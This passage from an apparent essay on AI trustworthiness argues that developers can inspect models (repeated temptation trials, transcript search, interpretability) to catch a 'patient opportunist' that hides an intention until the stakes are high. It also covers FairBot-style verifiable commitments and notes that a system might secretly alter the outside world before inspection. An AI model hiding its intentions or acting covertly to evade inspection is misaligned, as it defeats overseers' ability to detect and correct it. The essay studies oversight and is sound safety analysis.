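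The best reply is that developers can examine a model in ways that nobody can examine a person. An employer could not put a job applicant through the same temptation 43 times without the applicant remembering the earlier trials. Anthropic could search hundreds of millions of transcripts of its models' work, while the diamond dealers had only gossip. Researchers can also look at the calculations inside a model, where they might find signs of an intention it has never acted on. Such signs would distinguish a patient opportunist from an honest system before the stakes were high, which a record of ordinary tasks cannot do.

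In theory, inspection could even make promises binding. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a simple program called FairBot, which cooperates with another program only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Two FairBots that can read each other's code cooperate, even if different people wrote them in different programming languages. Each program benefits from being one that keeps its side of the deal, because the other can check.

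People cannot yet read a large model in this way. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay on how AI systems might make credible promises to one another, points out that researchers still mostly don't understand the nervous system of a worm with 302 neurons. It adds that researchers who understand some of a system's decisions may still be unable to verify what it will do in a particular negotiation. Before anyone inspects a system, it could also have secretly changed something in the outside world.

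Partial inspection is still useful. If it exposed half of all patient opportunists and never flagged an honest system, a clean result would lower the chance that the system is one from 10 per cent to about 5, which a million ordinary tasks could not do. Inspection is less useful for the promise that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind, because the inspectors would also have to work out how a much more capable successor would decide, before that successor existed.
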